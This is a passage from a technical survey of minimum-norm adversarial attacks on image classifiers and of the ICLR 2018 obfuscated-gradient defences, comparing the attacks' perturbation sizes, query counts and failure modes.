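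When the attacks aimed at the hardest class, DeepFool's average ℓ2 perturbations were 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the adaptive trust-region attack's, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 times for the nearest class. Yao and colleagues gave both attacks the same target, so the choice of class cannot explain the gap. The gap probably widened because a linear approximation is less accurate over the longer distance to a far boundary, where DeepFool's unlimited step causes larger errors. As listed, however, the trust-region attack stops at any wrong label, so it may not have reached the hardest class in every case.

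Yao and colleagues also report that in this test their worst ℓ2 case on the wide residual network was 3.9 times better than DeepFool's. Their table gives 8.74% for DeepFool and 6.23% for the trust-region attack, a factor of only 1.4. The largest factor in any of their tables is about 3.7, for the fixed-radius version on VGG-16.

All these networks were undefended, and every competent attack succeeds against such networks. The results therefore show that the attack finds small perturbations, but not whether it would succeed where another attack fails. Later benchmarks also ran it against defended models.

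### Time and training

On ResNet-50, the trust-region attack took 1.02 seconds per image and the Carlini–Wagner attack took 27.04 seconds. At these speeds, attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 14 hours instead of almost 16 days. Yao and colleagues measured the largest speed-up, a factor of 37.5, on VGG-16. The speed-up was 15 on AlexNet and at most 14.5 on the CIFAR-10 networks. DeepFool was faster than the trust-region attack but produced larger perturbations.

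These times are for a single Titan Xp graphics processor and depend on how efficiently each attack was programmed as well as on the number of queries. The example commands in *TRAttack*, the paper's code library, allow up to 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. These limits correspond to at most about 4,000 and 10,000 queries per image, compared with about 400,000 in the longest Carlini–Wagner runs. The trust-region attack usually needs fewer because it stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

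Speed matters even more for adversarial training, for which Yao and colleagues considered the Carlini–Wagner attack too slow. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 83.50% with ordinary training, 84.32% with FGSM examples and 87.79% with examples from the ℓ∞ trust-region attack. They measured accuracy on unaltered images because they wanted the network to generalise better, so the results do not show that any of these networks was more robust. They present the experiment only as an illustration.

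### JumpReLU

The trust-region attack soon served to test a defence. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed replacing the ReLUs of a trained network with units that ignore small signals:

J(z) = 0 if z ≤ κ, and J(z) = z if z > κ.

With κ = 0, this is an ordinary ReLU. A larger κ suppresses more of the small signals that a perturbation might add, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images. The defender can tune κ on a trained network without retraining it.

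Erichson and colleagues tested the defence on networks trained on clean images and on networks trained partly on FGSM examples. They used FGSM only in training, and tested with PGD, DeepFool and the trust-region attack. Because the Carlini–Wagner attack needed about an hour for 300 CIFAR-10 images, they used the trust-region attack instead. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with κ = 0.07. The PGD column gives accuracy. DeepFool and the trust-region attack fooled the network on every image, so their columns give the average relative perturbation.

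| Training | Units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 7 steps | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ2 | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ReLU | 94.31 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Clean | JumpReLU | 92.58 | 0.95 | 14.3 | 18.5 | 1.9 |
| With FGSM | ReLU | 93.72 | 60.43 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| With FGSM | JumpReLU | 93.01 | 67.89 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 6.1 |

DeepFool and the trust-region attack gave similar distances on the undefended network but very different ones on the networks with JumpReLU. Measured with DeepFool in ℓ∞ norm, JumpReLU made the clean-trained network about ten times as robust and the FGSM-trained one about seven times as robust. With the trust-region attack, these factors were about 1.5 and 1.3. The trust-region attack's distances are smaller, so they are tighter upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction.

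MobileNetV2, a compact network, shows the same pattern. With FGSM training, JumpReLU raised the average ℓ∞ perturbation from 4.7% to 62.6% for DeepFool, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% for the trust-region attack. Erichson and colleagues call the resistance to DeepFool "stellar", although they recognise that the trust-region attack is stronger.

The shape of the unit may explain why DeepFool did so badly. When a unit's input passes κ, its output jumps by κ. The derivative is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so the gradient does not reflect the jump. A full step to a linearised boundary can cross many such jumps and land somewhere the approximation did not predict, while an attack with a small radius crosses fewer before it recomputes the gradient. However, the trust-region attack had up to 1,000 steps and DeepFool only seven, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the radius.

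The accuracy of 67.89% under PGD is hard to interpret for a related reason. Each PGD step changed a pixel value by at most 0.01, so seven steps could change it by at most 0.07, whereas the other attacks could continue until they succeeded. We cannot tell from an average distance how many images had an adversarial perturbation within that limit. More PGD steps fooled more images, and Erichson and colleagues present this as a benefit of the defence because an attacker must use more computation.

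They also generated adversarial examples on the network with ordinary ReLUs and tested them on the same network with JumpReLU. For the wide residual network trained on clean images, accuracy was 0.39% on PGD examples and 45.90% on trust-region examples. The trust-region attack stops at the first error, so its examples lie just beyond the original boundary, and a slight shift in that boundary restores the correct label. PGD keeps raising the loss after the first error, which puts its examples further past the boundary. The lower accuracy on PGD examples therefore does not mean that PGD is better at finding small perturbations.

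Larger perturbations should at least be easier to detect. Erichson and colleagues combined their defence, JumpReLU, with an existing detector and measured how well it separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding JumpReLU raised the score from 73.41 to 78.24 for DeepFool's ℓ∞ examples and from 72.47 to 74.71 for trust-region examples. The gain was again smaller for the trust-region attack, which needed smaller perturbations.

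The trust-region attack was less effective against a randomised version of the defence, which draws a new κ between 60% and 100% of a chosen maximum for every forward pass. On the FGSM-trained wide residual network, the attack still failed on 29.27% of images after 1,000 steps, and the average perturbation rose from 6.1% to 18.1%. DeepFool still fooled the network on every image, though with an average perturbation of about 44%. Erichson and colleagues concluded that randomness can improve robustness, but acknowledged that it works by obscuring the gradients and that such defences had already failed elsewhere.

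Randomness interferes with the trust-region attack in particular. The ratio compares margins from two forward passes, and if each pass uses a different κ, part of the difference comes from κ rather than the step. A low ratio may then shrink the radius even though the direction was good. The stopping rule is also unreliable, because a single draw of κ can produce an error that disappears on the next pass. An attacker could average margins and gradients over several draws before each step, but this would take more queries. Without such a test, the 29.27% is an upper bound from an attack not designed for random networks.

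## Attacks that follow the decision boundary, and other constrained searches

The trust-region attack starts at the clean image and stops as soon as the label changes, so it never shortens the perturbation it has found. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) presented an attack that instead starts from an image the network already misclassifies, which may look nothing like the clean one, and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image.

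The idea comes from the Boundary Attack of 2017, which Brendel and colleagues designed for attackers who can see only the predicted label. It tries random steps near the boundary and rejects the unsuitable ones. The 2019 attack uses the gradient to calculate each step, so it needs white-box access but avoids most of the trial and error.

### One step along the boundary

In their experiments, Brendel and colleagues started from the sample closest to the clean image in ℓ2 norm among those the network assigned to another class. They then used a binary search of at most 10 steps along the line between the two images to find a point close to the boundary.

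Let z be the current image, m(z) its smallest margin over all rival classes, and b the gradient of that margin at z. The attack chooses the next step s by solving

minimise ‖x − z − s‖ over s, subject to bᵀs = −m(z), ‖s‖₂ ≤ r and z + s ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The attack chooses the step s that minimises the new image's distance from the clean image x, in whichever norm the attacker cares about. The first condition puts the new image on the estimated boundary, where the linear approximation m(z) + bᵀs equals zero. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, but the code includes it.) The other conditions keep the step within a trust region, always measured in the ℓ2 norm, and the pixels within their limits. Because the distance is the objective and the margin is a constraint, the attack needs no penalty constant to balance them.

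For the ℓ2 norm, the solution has a simple form as long as no pixel reaches its limit. Write v = x − z for the direction to the clean image. Then

s = −(m(z)/‖b‖₂²) b + ρ(v − (bᵀv/‖b‖₂²) b).

The first term leads to the estimated boundary by the shortest path. The second is perpendicular to the first and follows the boundary as directly as possible towards the clean image. If the whole step fits inside the radius r, ρ is 1. Otherwise the attack lowers ρ until the step has length r. Brendel's code, *BrendelBethge attacks* (2019), handles pixel limits by setting any pixel that would leave its range to the limit, then solving again for the remaining pixels.

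Take two pixels and the margin m(δ) = 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, where δ is the perturbation. The nearest boundary point is (0.12, 0.16), at a distance of 0.2. Suppose that the binary search has ended at (−0.2, 0.4), which is on the boundary at a distance of 0.447. With r = 0.1, every step is (0.08, −0.06), and the attack proceeds as follows:

| Step | δ | Margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.20, 0.40) | 0 | 0.447 |
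| 1 | (−0.12, 0.34) | 0 | 0.361 |
| 2 | (−0.04, 0.28) | 0 | 0.283 |
| 3 | (0.04, 0.22) | 0 | 0.224 |
| 4 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 0.200 |

The margin stays at zero because this boundary is straight. A network's boundary is curved, so each step ends slightly off it, and the first term of the next step corrects the error.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the code runs a binary search over ε, the largest change it allows to any pixel. For each trial ε, it keeps every pixel within ε of its clean value and computes the shortest step to the estimated boundary under those limits. If such a step exists and fits inside the trust region, the code tries a smaller ε, and otherwise a larger one. The search takes about 20 rounds but no additional queries, because z, b and m(z) stay the same. In the two-pixel example, the ℓ∞ attack would go slightly further along the boundary, to (1/7, 1/7).

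In practice, the code aims slightly inside the misclassified region instead of exactly at the boundary, and averages b over recent steps to reduce noise. If the estimated boundary is out of reach, the code takes the largest permitted step towards it.

The attack can fail before its first step if it has no misclassified image to start from. The usage notes in the repository *brendel bethge attack* recommend starting from other images in the dataset, because the default method, which adds random noise, sometimes finds no starting point.

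### Flat gradients near the clean image

A margin that is flat around the clean image shows why the starting point matters. Let

m(δ) = 1 − 5·max(δ − 0.3, 0),

with δ between 0 and 1. Every δ above 0.5 causes an error, but the gradient at δ = 0 is exactly zero. FGSM therefore returns the clean image. The Carlini–Wagner attack also stays where it is, because neither its loss nor its distance term has a slope there. The trust-region attack has no direction to follow, and its ratio becomes zero divided by zero. PGD escapes only if its random start lands beyond 0.3. An attack that starts at δ = 1 finds the boundary at 0.5 by binary search, and the slope there is −5. With more than one pixel, that gradient would show it how to continue along the boundary.

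Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, and that attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's can get stuck in regions far from it. This is plausible when a network's probabilities saturate, because the two leading classes are equally probable at the boundary however large the logits are elsewhere. The argument also fits the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose first layer discards pixel values below a threshold.

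The approach still needs a usable gradient at the boundary. If a defence rounds the pixels before classifying them, the margin changes in jumps and its gradient may be zero there too. Brendel's code stops when the squared length of b falls below 10⁻¹³. The search is also local, so if the network misclassifies several separate regions, the attack can follow the edge of one and miss another that is closer to the clean image.

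### Tests on six networks

Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on an undefended ResNet-50 and five defended networks. Three of the defended networks were Mądry and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and a distilled MNIST network. A third MNIST network had a proof of 94.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The fifth defended network used logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, on reduced ImageNet images. Its designers had claimed 27.9% accuracy at 16/255, but other researchers had already lowered this to 0.6%.

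The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images. The ℓ∞ columns give accuracy in per cent at the budget ε. Brendel and colleagues chose ε so that the best attack would leave roughly half the images correctly classified. The ℓ2 columns give the median perturbation length. "Boundary" is their own attack, and DDN is a faster alternative to the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | ε | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD with Adam, ℓ∞ | Boundary, ℓ∞ | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | DDN, ℓ2 | Boundary, ℓ2 |
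|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 0.33 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Provable, MNIST | 0.15 | 76.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Distilled, MNIST | 0.1 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Logit pairing, ImageNet | 0.0015 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 42.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0006 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

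The boundary attack matched or beat the others in every case, but its margin varied widely. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, its figure was only 0.1 points lower than PGD's, which supports their view that PGD was close to the best attack there. On their MNIST network, its median ℓ2 perturbation was about a third as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack's, probably in large part because of the thresholds in the network's first layer. PGD also did well on the distilled network, so the rounding problem that had stopped earlier attacks on such networks evidently did not arise here.

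The large ℓ∞ gains on ImageNet were measured at two budgets, both less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the images in an ordinary file would erase the perturbations. The results show that the boundary attack optimises better at very small distances, but they provide little evidence about attacks at the usual budgets.

In targeted tests, only PGD with Adam did better than the boundary attack, leaving the logit-pairing network with 0.6% accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 0.9%. Brendel and colleagues also made a version that minimises the number of changed pixels. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it changed a median of 7.1% of the pixels in untargeted tests, compared with 22.8% for the saliency-map attack.

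In these comparisons, Brendel and colleagues ran every attack five times on each image for each of its settings and kept the best result. The Carlini–Wagner attack had as many as 96 settings, so too little tuning is unlikely to explain its longer perturbations. A single run of any of the attacks would do worse than the reported figures. The boundary attack's performance fell by only 4% with one setting instead of eight, but by 15% to 19% when it was also limited to one run instead of five. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack lost about as much under the same restriction to one setting and one run.

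The boundary attack was much less sensitive to a bad setting than the Carlini–Wagner attack. Making the boundary attack's radius 100 times too large or too small changed performance by less than 15%, whereas a step size wrong by a factor of 10 made the Carlini–Wagner attack almost 50% worse. One radius also worked for all six networks, while using the same settings for all of them made the Carlini–Wagner attack a further 16% worse.

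For the ℓ2 norm, Brendel and colleagues found that their attack needed far fewer queries than the Carlini–Wagner attack and no more than DDN did. By default, the code runs at most 100 steps, or about 200 queries, plus those needed to find the starting point. These counts exclude the computation needed to solve for each step. Brendel and colleagues report that this computation adds little to the running time, but *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as relatively demanding computationally.

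### Decoupled direction and norm

The penalty constant c in the Carlini–Wagner attack is hard to choose because the best value differs so much between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best values on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Their attack, DDN, replaces the penalty with a target length ε, stored separately from the perturbation δ. At each step, it moves δ along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scaled to a set length so that the gradient's magnitude does not affect the step size. It then multiplies ε by 0.95 if the current image is misclassified and by 1.05 if it is not, and rescales δ to length ε. The gradient therefore affects only the direction of the perturbation, not its length. When the search alternates between the two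 sides of the decision boundary, each pair of steps multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length continues to shrink slowly.

On an undefended MNIST network, DDN used 100 gradients per image and found perturbations only 4% longer on average than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used about 54,000. On ImageNet, DDN succeeded on every image with 300 steps, and its perturbations had an average length of 0.375, compared with 0.469 for Carlini–Wagner. DDN took about 30 minutes to attack 1,000 images, while Carlini–Wagner took 35 hours.

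Rony and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. The network still classified 93.1% of images correctly under DeepFool, 73.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, 69.9% under DDN, and 67.3% when they counted the best of the three attacks for each image. A year later, the boundary attack reached a median perturbation size of 1.15, which implied an accuracy of at most about 50% at the same budget. All of these attacks take many steps, yet the upper bound on the network's accuracy fell by more than 40 points between DeepFool and the boundary attack.

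Because DDN is fast, Rony and colleagues could use it for adversarial training. Their MNIST network kept 87.2% accuracy at that budget under the same three attacks. It had an advantage because they trained it against ℓ2 perturbations, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against ℓ∞ ones.

### Fast minimum-norm attacks

DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm and needs a starting value for ε. Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, removes both limits. It also updates δ and ε in turn, but it follows the logit difference instead of the cross-entropy loss, and it shortens δ only when δ is longer than ε. DDN's constant rescaling causes trouble in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. Until FMN finds its first error, it sets

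ε = ‖δ‖ + m(x + δ)/‖∇m(x + δ)‖,

which adds the estimated distance to the boundary to the current length. The gradient's norm is the one that matches the chosen perturbation norm, as in the trust-region attack's choice of class. After the first error, FMN raises or lowers ε by a small percentage according to the label, and this percentage shrinks during the run to damp the oscillation. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN was faster and found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and when minimising the number of changed pixels, and that it did about as well as the best of them in ℓ2.

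Later work shows that tuning FMN's settings helps, although Pintor and colleagues described the attack as robust to the choice of settings. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule interchangeable. For each combination, it runs the attack with some trial settings, fits a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size from the settings, and uses the model to choose which settings to try next. On 12 defended networks, it found smaller perturbations than the competing attacks. The search needs no tuning by hand, but it has to be repeated for each network because the best settings can differ, so an evaluation takes more computation.

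### Multipliers that adjust themselves

Augmented Lagrangian methods keep a penalty but adjust its weight during the search. The weight λ is called a multiplier. The one-variable problem from the section on the Carlini–Wagner attack shows how this works: make δ² as small as possible while keeping 1 − δ at or below zero. A textbook method minimises

δ² + λ(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)²,

then adds 2(1 − δ) to λ and repeats. From λ = 0, the successive solutions are δ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while λ rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. They approach δ = 1 and λ = 2, and 2 is also the smallest penalty constant that works in the Carlini–Wagner version. The method finds the right weight in one search, instead of repeating the whole search for every trial value of c. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the textbook version was still too slow for attacks, because it has to solve each minimisation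 before it can change λ. The paper's attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multipliers together at every step and uses a moving average to keep the multipliers from jumping. It also works with measures of visible difference between images, not just norms.

Primal-dual methods likewise update the perturbation (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together. *PDPGD* (2021) does this and also avoids the swinging between pixels that occurred in Carlini and Wagner's first ℓ∞ attack. It leaves the norm out of the gradient step, then applies a proximal step, which finds the best compromise between a small norm and closeness to the point just reached. For the ℓ∞ norm, this lowers all the largest changes to a common ceiling at once. For ℓ2, it shortens the whole perturbation by a fixed length. It can also minimise the number of changed pixels, for which an ordinary gradient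 is useless because it is zero almost everywhere.

### Sequential quadratic programming

Sequential quadratic programming replaces a constrained problem with a series of simpler ones, each with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2022) applies it to targeted attacks with a method called SQUAT, which starts from an image of the target class. Each step uses linear approximations of the logits to find the image closest to the clean one for which the target's logit is at least as large as every other. This is nearly the step of Brendel and colleagues without the trust region. The constraints replace the penalty, and solving for the step also gives the multipliers. After about 2,000 such steps, SQUAT takes about 20 more that include the constraints' second derivatives. These second derivatives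 are zero almost everywhere for the logits of a ReLU network, so the later steps would differ from the earlier ones only in length.

Beuzeville and colleagues compared the attacks on 500 MNIST images, using three versions of a small convolutional network. One was trained normally, one adversarially with DDN, and one with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, against ℓ∞ perturbations. For an untargeted comparison, they took SQUAT's best result over all target classes. FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also stays close to the boundary but has no step size to set. The table gives median ℓ2 distances and the approximate number of queries per image on the TRADES network.

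| Attack | Ordinary training | DDN training | TRADES | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 54,000 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 | 8,000 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 48,000 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 8,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 60,000 |

The longest median distance is only 7% above the shortest on the ordinary network, but 67% above it on the TRADES network. An attack that looks adequate on undefended networks can therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of a defended one. ALMA did best on both defended networks and used about a seventh of SQUAT's queries. SQUAT's second derivatives required many queries because Beuzeville and colleagues computed the whole Hessian, which took about 784 forward and 784 backward passes each time.

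### Step sizes without a ratio test

None of the step-size rules described for the attacks in this section uses the ratio test of Yao and colleagues' trust-region attack, which compares the predicted and actual changes in the margin:

| Attack | What sets the step or the perturbation size |
|---|---|
| Boundary attack | a radius chosen in advance; the code sometimes halves it when progress stalls |
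| DDN | the label changes the perturbation's length by 5%; the gradient step shrinks on a schedule |
| FMN | the estimated distance to the boundary, then the label; both step sizes shrink on a schedule |
| ALMA | a learning rate that adapts to the distance measure |
| SQUAT | a fixed fraction of the computed step, chosen for each network |

In Brendel's code, the trust region's radius never grows after being halved. By default it starts at d, the number of pixel values, although no step within the pixel limits can be longer than √d. Unless the user sets a smaller starting radius, the trust region therefore has no effect until the radius has shrunk considerably.

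A rule that uses only the label can change the perturbation's length in the wrong direction. On the curved margin of the first section, m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 6δ², errors occur only between 0.211 and 0.789. If DDN starts with ε = 1, its usual setting, it lands beyond that interval, where the label is correct, so it lengthens the perturbation and never finds an error. The trust-region attack recovered from the same start because its ratio test shortened the next step. If DDN starts with ε = 0.1, it reaches 0.218 after 16 steps and then shrinks to 0.212. This is closer to the minimum than the 0.25 at which the trust-region attack stopped when it started with a small radius, because DDN keeps shortening the perturbation after the first error.

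Fixed step factors need tuning. In short trials on the TRADES network, SQUAT's median distance was 1.68 with a step factor of 0.4 but 2.01 with 0.5. A ratio test could have detected steps that were too long, but it would not have helped on the flat margin described earlier, where the gradient predicts no change.

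## The ICLR 2018 defences and the tests for misleading gradients

An attack that follows gradients fails when the gradients are misleading, however well its steps are chosen. By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences with iterated attacks, and several new defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on misleading gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets their designers had set.

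The nine defences were all those accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers did not intend it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, rather than masking that a network learns in one-step training. For four defences, the table gives the robust accuracy that their designers reported and the accuracy that remained after the new attacks, both in per cent. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

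| Defence | Data | Budget | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | normalised ℓ2, 0.01 | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46 | 9 |

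Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, which kept 47% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, and a related method, which kept 15% at up to 0.015. The attacks did not refute the claims made for either. Thermometer encoding weakened adversarial training, since the combination kept only 30%. Its designers had trained the network against their own attack, which was weaker than the one Athalye and colleagues used.

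### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because part of the defence has no useful derivative or because of rounding errors, as in defensive distillation. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of these digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

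Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the part that lacks a useful derivative with a similar function that has one. Many defences first process the image with a function g that changes it only slightly, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attack can treat the derivative of g as 1.

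Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value x to the nearest tenth, g(x), and the margin is then 2.8 − 5g(x). At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.3 and its true gradient is zero, so FGSM does not change x. BPDA uses the slope −5 and increases x. With steps of 0.02, the values 0.52 and 0.54 still round to 0.5, but 0.56 rounds to 0.6, where the margin is −0.2.

For thermometer encoding with l levels, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump in the k-th digit with the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1) in the backward pass. (Their paper rounds this ramp down to obtain the digit, but it must be rounded up.) Using such a replacement in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

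Ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem, because a perturbation can switch ReLUs on or off and change which inputs a pooling layer selects. Lee and Chandrakasan smoothed both operations in the backward pass and retried the attack on the images where it had failed. For a wide residual network on SVHN, this cut accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69%, but accuracy under PGD only from 4.06% to 3.79%. They attribute the difference to PGD's shorter steps, which switch fewer units.

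### Random gradients

Some defences change the network or the image at random on every pass. A gradient from one pass is then correct only for that draw. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, instead averages the gradient over k draws t₁, …, t_k of the random change:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y).

Suppose the slope of the margin is −5 on half of the draws and +3 on the other half, which averages to −1. A sign step based on one draw goes the wrong way half the time, so a long series of such steps makes no progress on average. Averaging 25 draws gives the wrong sign about 11% of the time, and averaging 100 draws does so less than 1% of the time, but each step then takes 25 or 100 times as many queries.

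The random resizing and padding defence scales an ImageNet picture to between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 patterns. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of patterns and said a larger attack was computationally impossible. EOT avoids this problem by using only a sample of patterns at each step. It made the network output the chosen target class for every image, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

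Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some units' outputs to zero and is more likely to keep the large ones. Its designers tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031, but they had implemented the defence incorrectly. They had left out the original's averaging of predictions over many passes, then weakened the pruning to keep clean accuracy up. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the attack failed on the correct version, reaching the target class less than half the time even with more than 10,000 steps.

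Examples made on the undefended network did better, reaching the target 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning in the forward pass but computed gradients without it, which is a form of BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the original verdict on the defence was right even though the experiment behind it was flawed.

Averaging is not always necessary. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes ensembles that pick a network at random for each prediction. When the networks shared an architecture and were trained in the ordinary way, plain PGD found perturbations that fooled all of them. More diverse ensembles resisted it. The paper also reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, so a differentiable network does not always give an attacker useful gradients.

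### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Before classification, they replace the input with a similar image that fits this model. The replacement takes many rounds of computation, and each round multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, while a factor of 1.5 enlarges it about 4 × 10¹⁷ times.

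The remedy is to reparameterise the search. Let g be the replacement procedure and write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that g leaves unchanged. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), so the attack can search over z without differentiating g. For Defense-GAN, h is the generative model. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images it can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would have 0% accuracy. The real procedure is imperfect and alters those images too, which stopped the attack from working. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also broke PixelDefend with BPDA, so the case study supports reparameterisation much less than it supports the other two remedies.

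### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack without a budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

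These signs follow from which images the attacks can reach. FGSM produces an image within the budget. An iterated attack with the same budget and the same access to the network could take the FGSM step first, continue from there, and return the best image it found, so it should never do worse than FGSM. Suppose that a network keeps 40% accuracy under FGSM and 60% under PGD. The FGSM result shows that the true robust accuracy is at most 40%, so the PGD figure is at least 20 points too high.

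This proves that PGD missed adversarial perturbations, but it does not show why. PGD can miss them even when no gradient is misleading, as with the linear margin 1 − 2δ and a budget of 1. FGSM goes to δ = 1 and causes an error, but PGD with 20 steps of 0.01 gets only to δ = 0.2, where the margin is still 0.6. Athalye and colleagues think that an iterated attack that loses to a one-step attack is probably stuck at a local optimum. Carlini and colleagues wrote a year later that such an iterated attack is often incorrect. They recommend plotting the loss at each step and trying shorter steps if the loss does not improve steadily.

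SABRE, a defence that filters images before classifying them, showed this sign because of a programming error. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that SABRE's published accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM. The evaluation code treated the filter's derivative as 1, as BPDA does, although the filter was differentiable and its real gradient was much more useful. Changing one line removed the approximation and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at 8/255. The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke all three. In one, a faulty rounding function gave gradients that pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. In another, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the direction of its steps lowered accuracy to 4%.

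Several signs of misleading gradients appeared together in an undefended residual network that reads marks on ballots. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the network kept 100% accuracy under PGD at every budget up to 255/255, but FGSM reduced it to 50% at 64/255 and to 0% at 255/255. The paper attributes this to rounding errors, and PGD's first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 ballot marks and empty bubbles tested. A zero gradient explains why PGD failed, but it should have stopped FGSM too, so the two attacks probably differed in some other way.

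### Passing the tests

A defence can show none of the five signs and still be weak. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that other researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and whose designers had reported that it passed all five checks. They trained ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. These are the accuracies in per cent at 4/255, where EOT averages 25 draws:

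| Network | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 61.72 | – | 50.94 | – |
| With noise | 71.24 | 60.64 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

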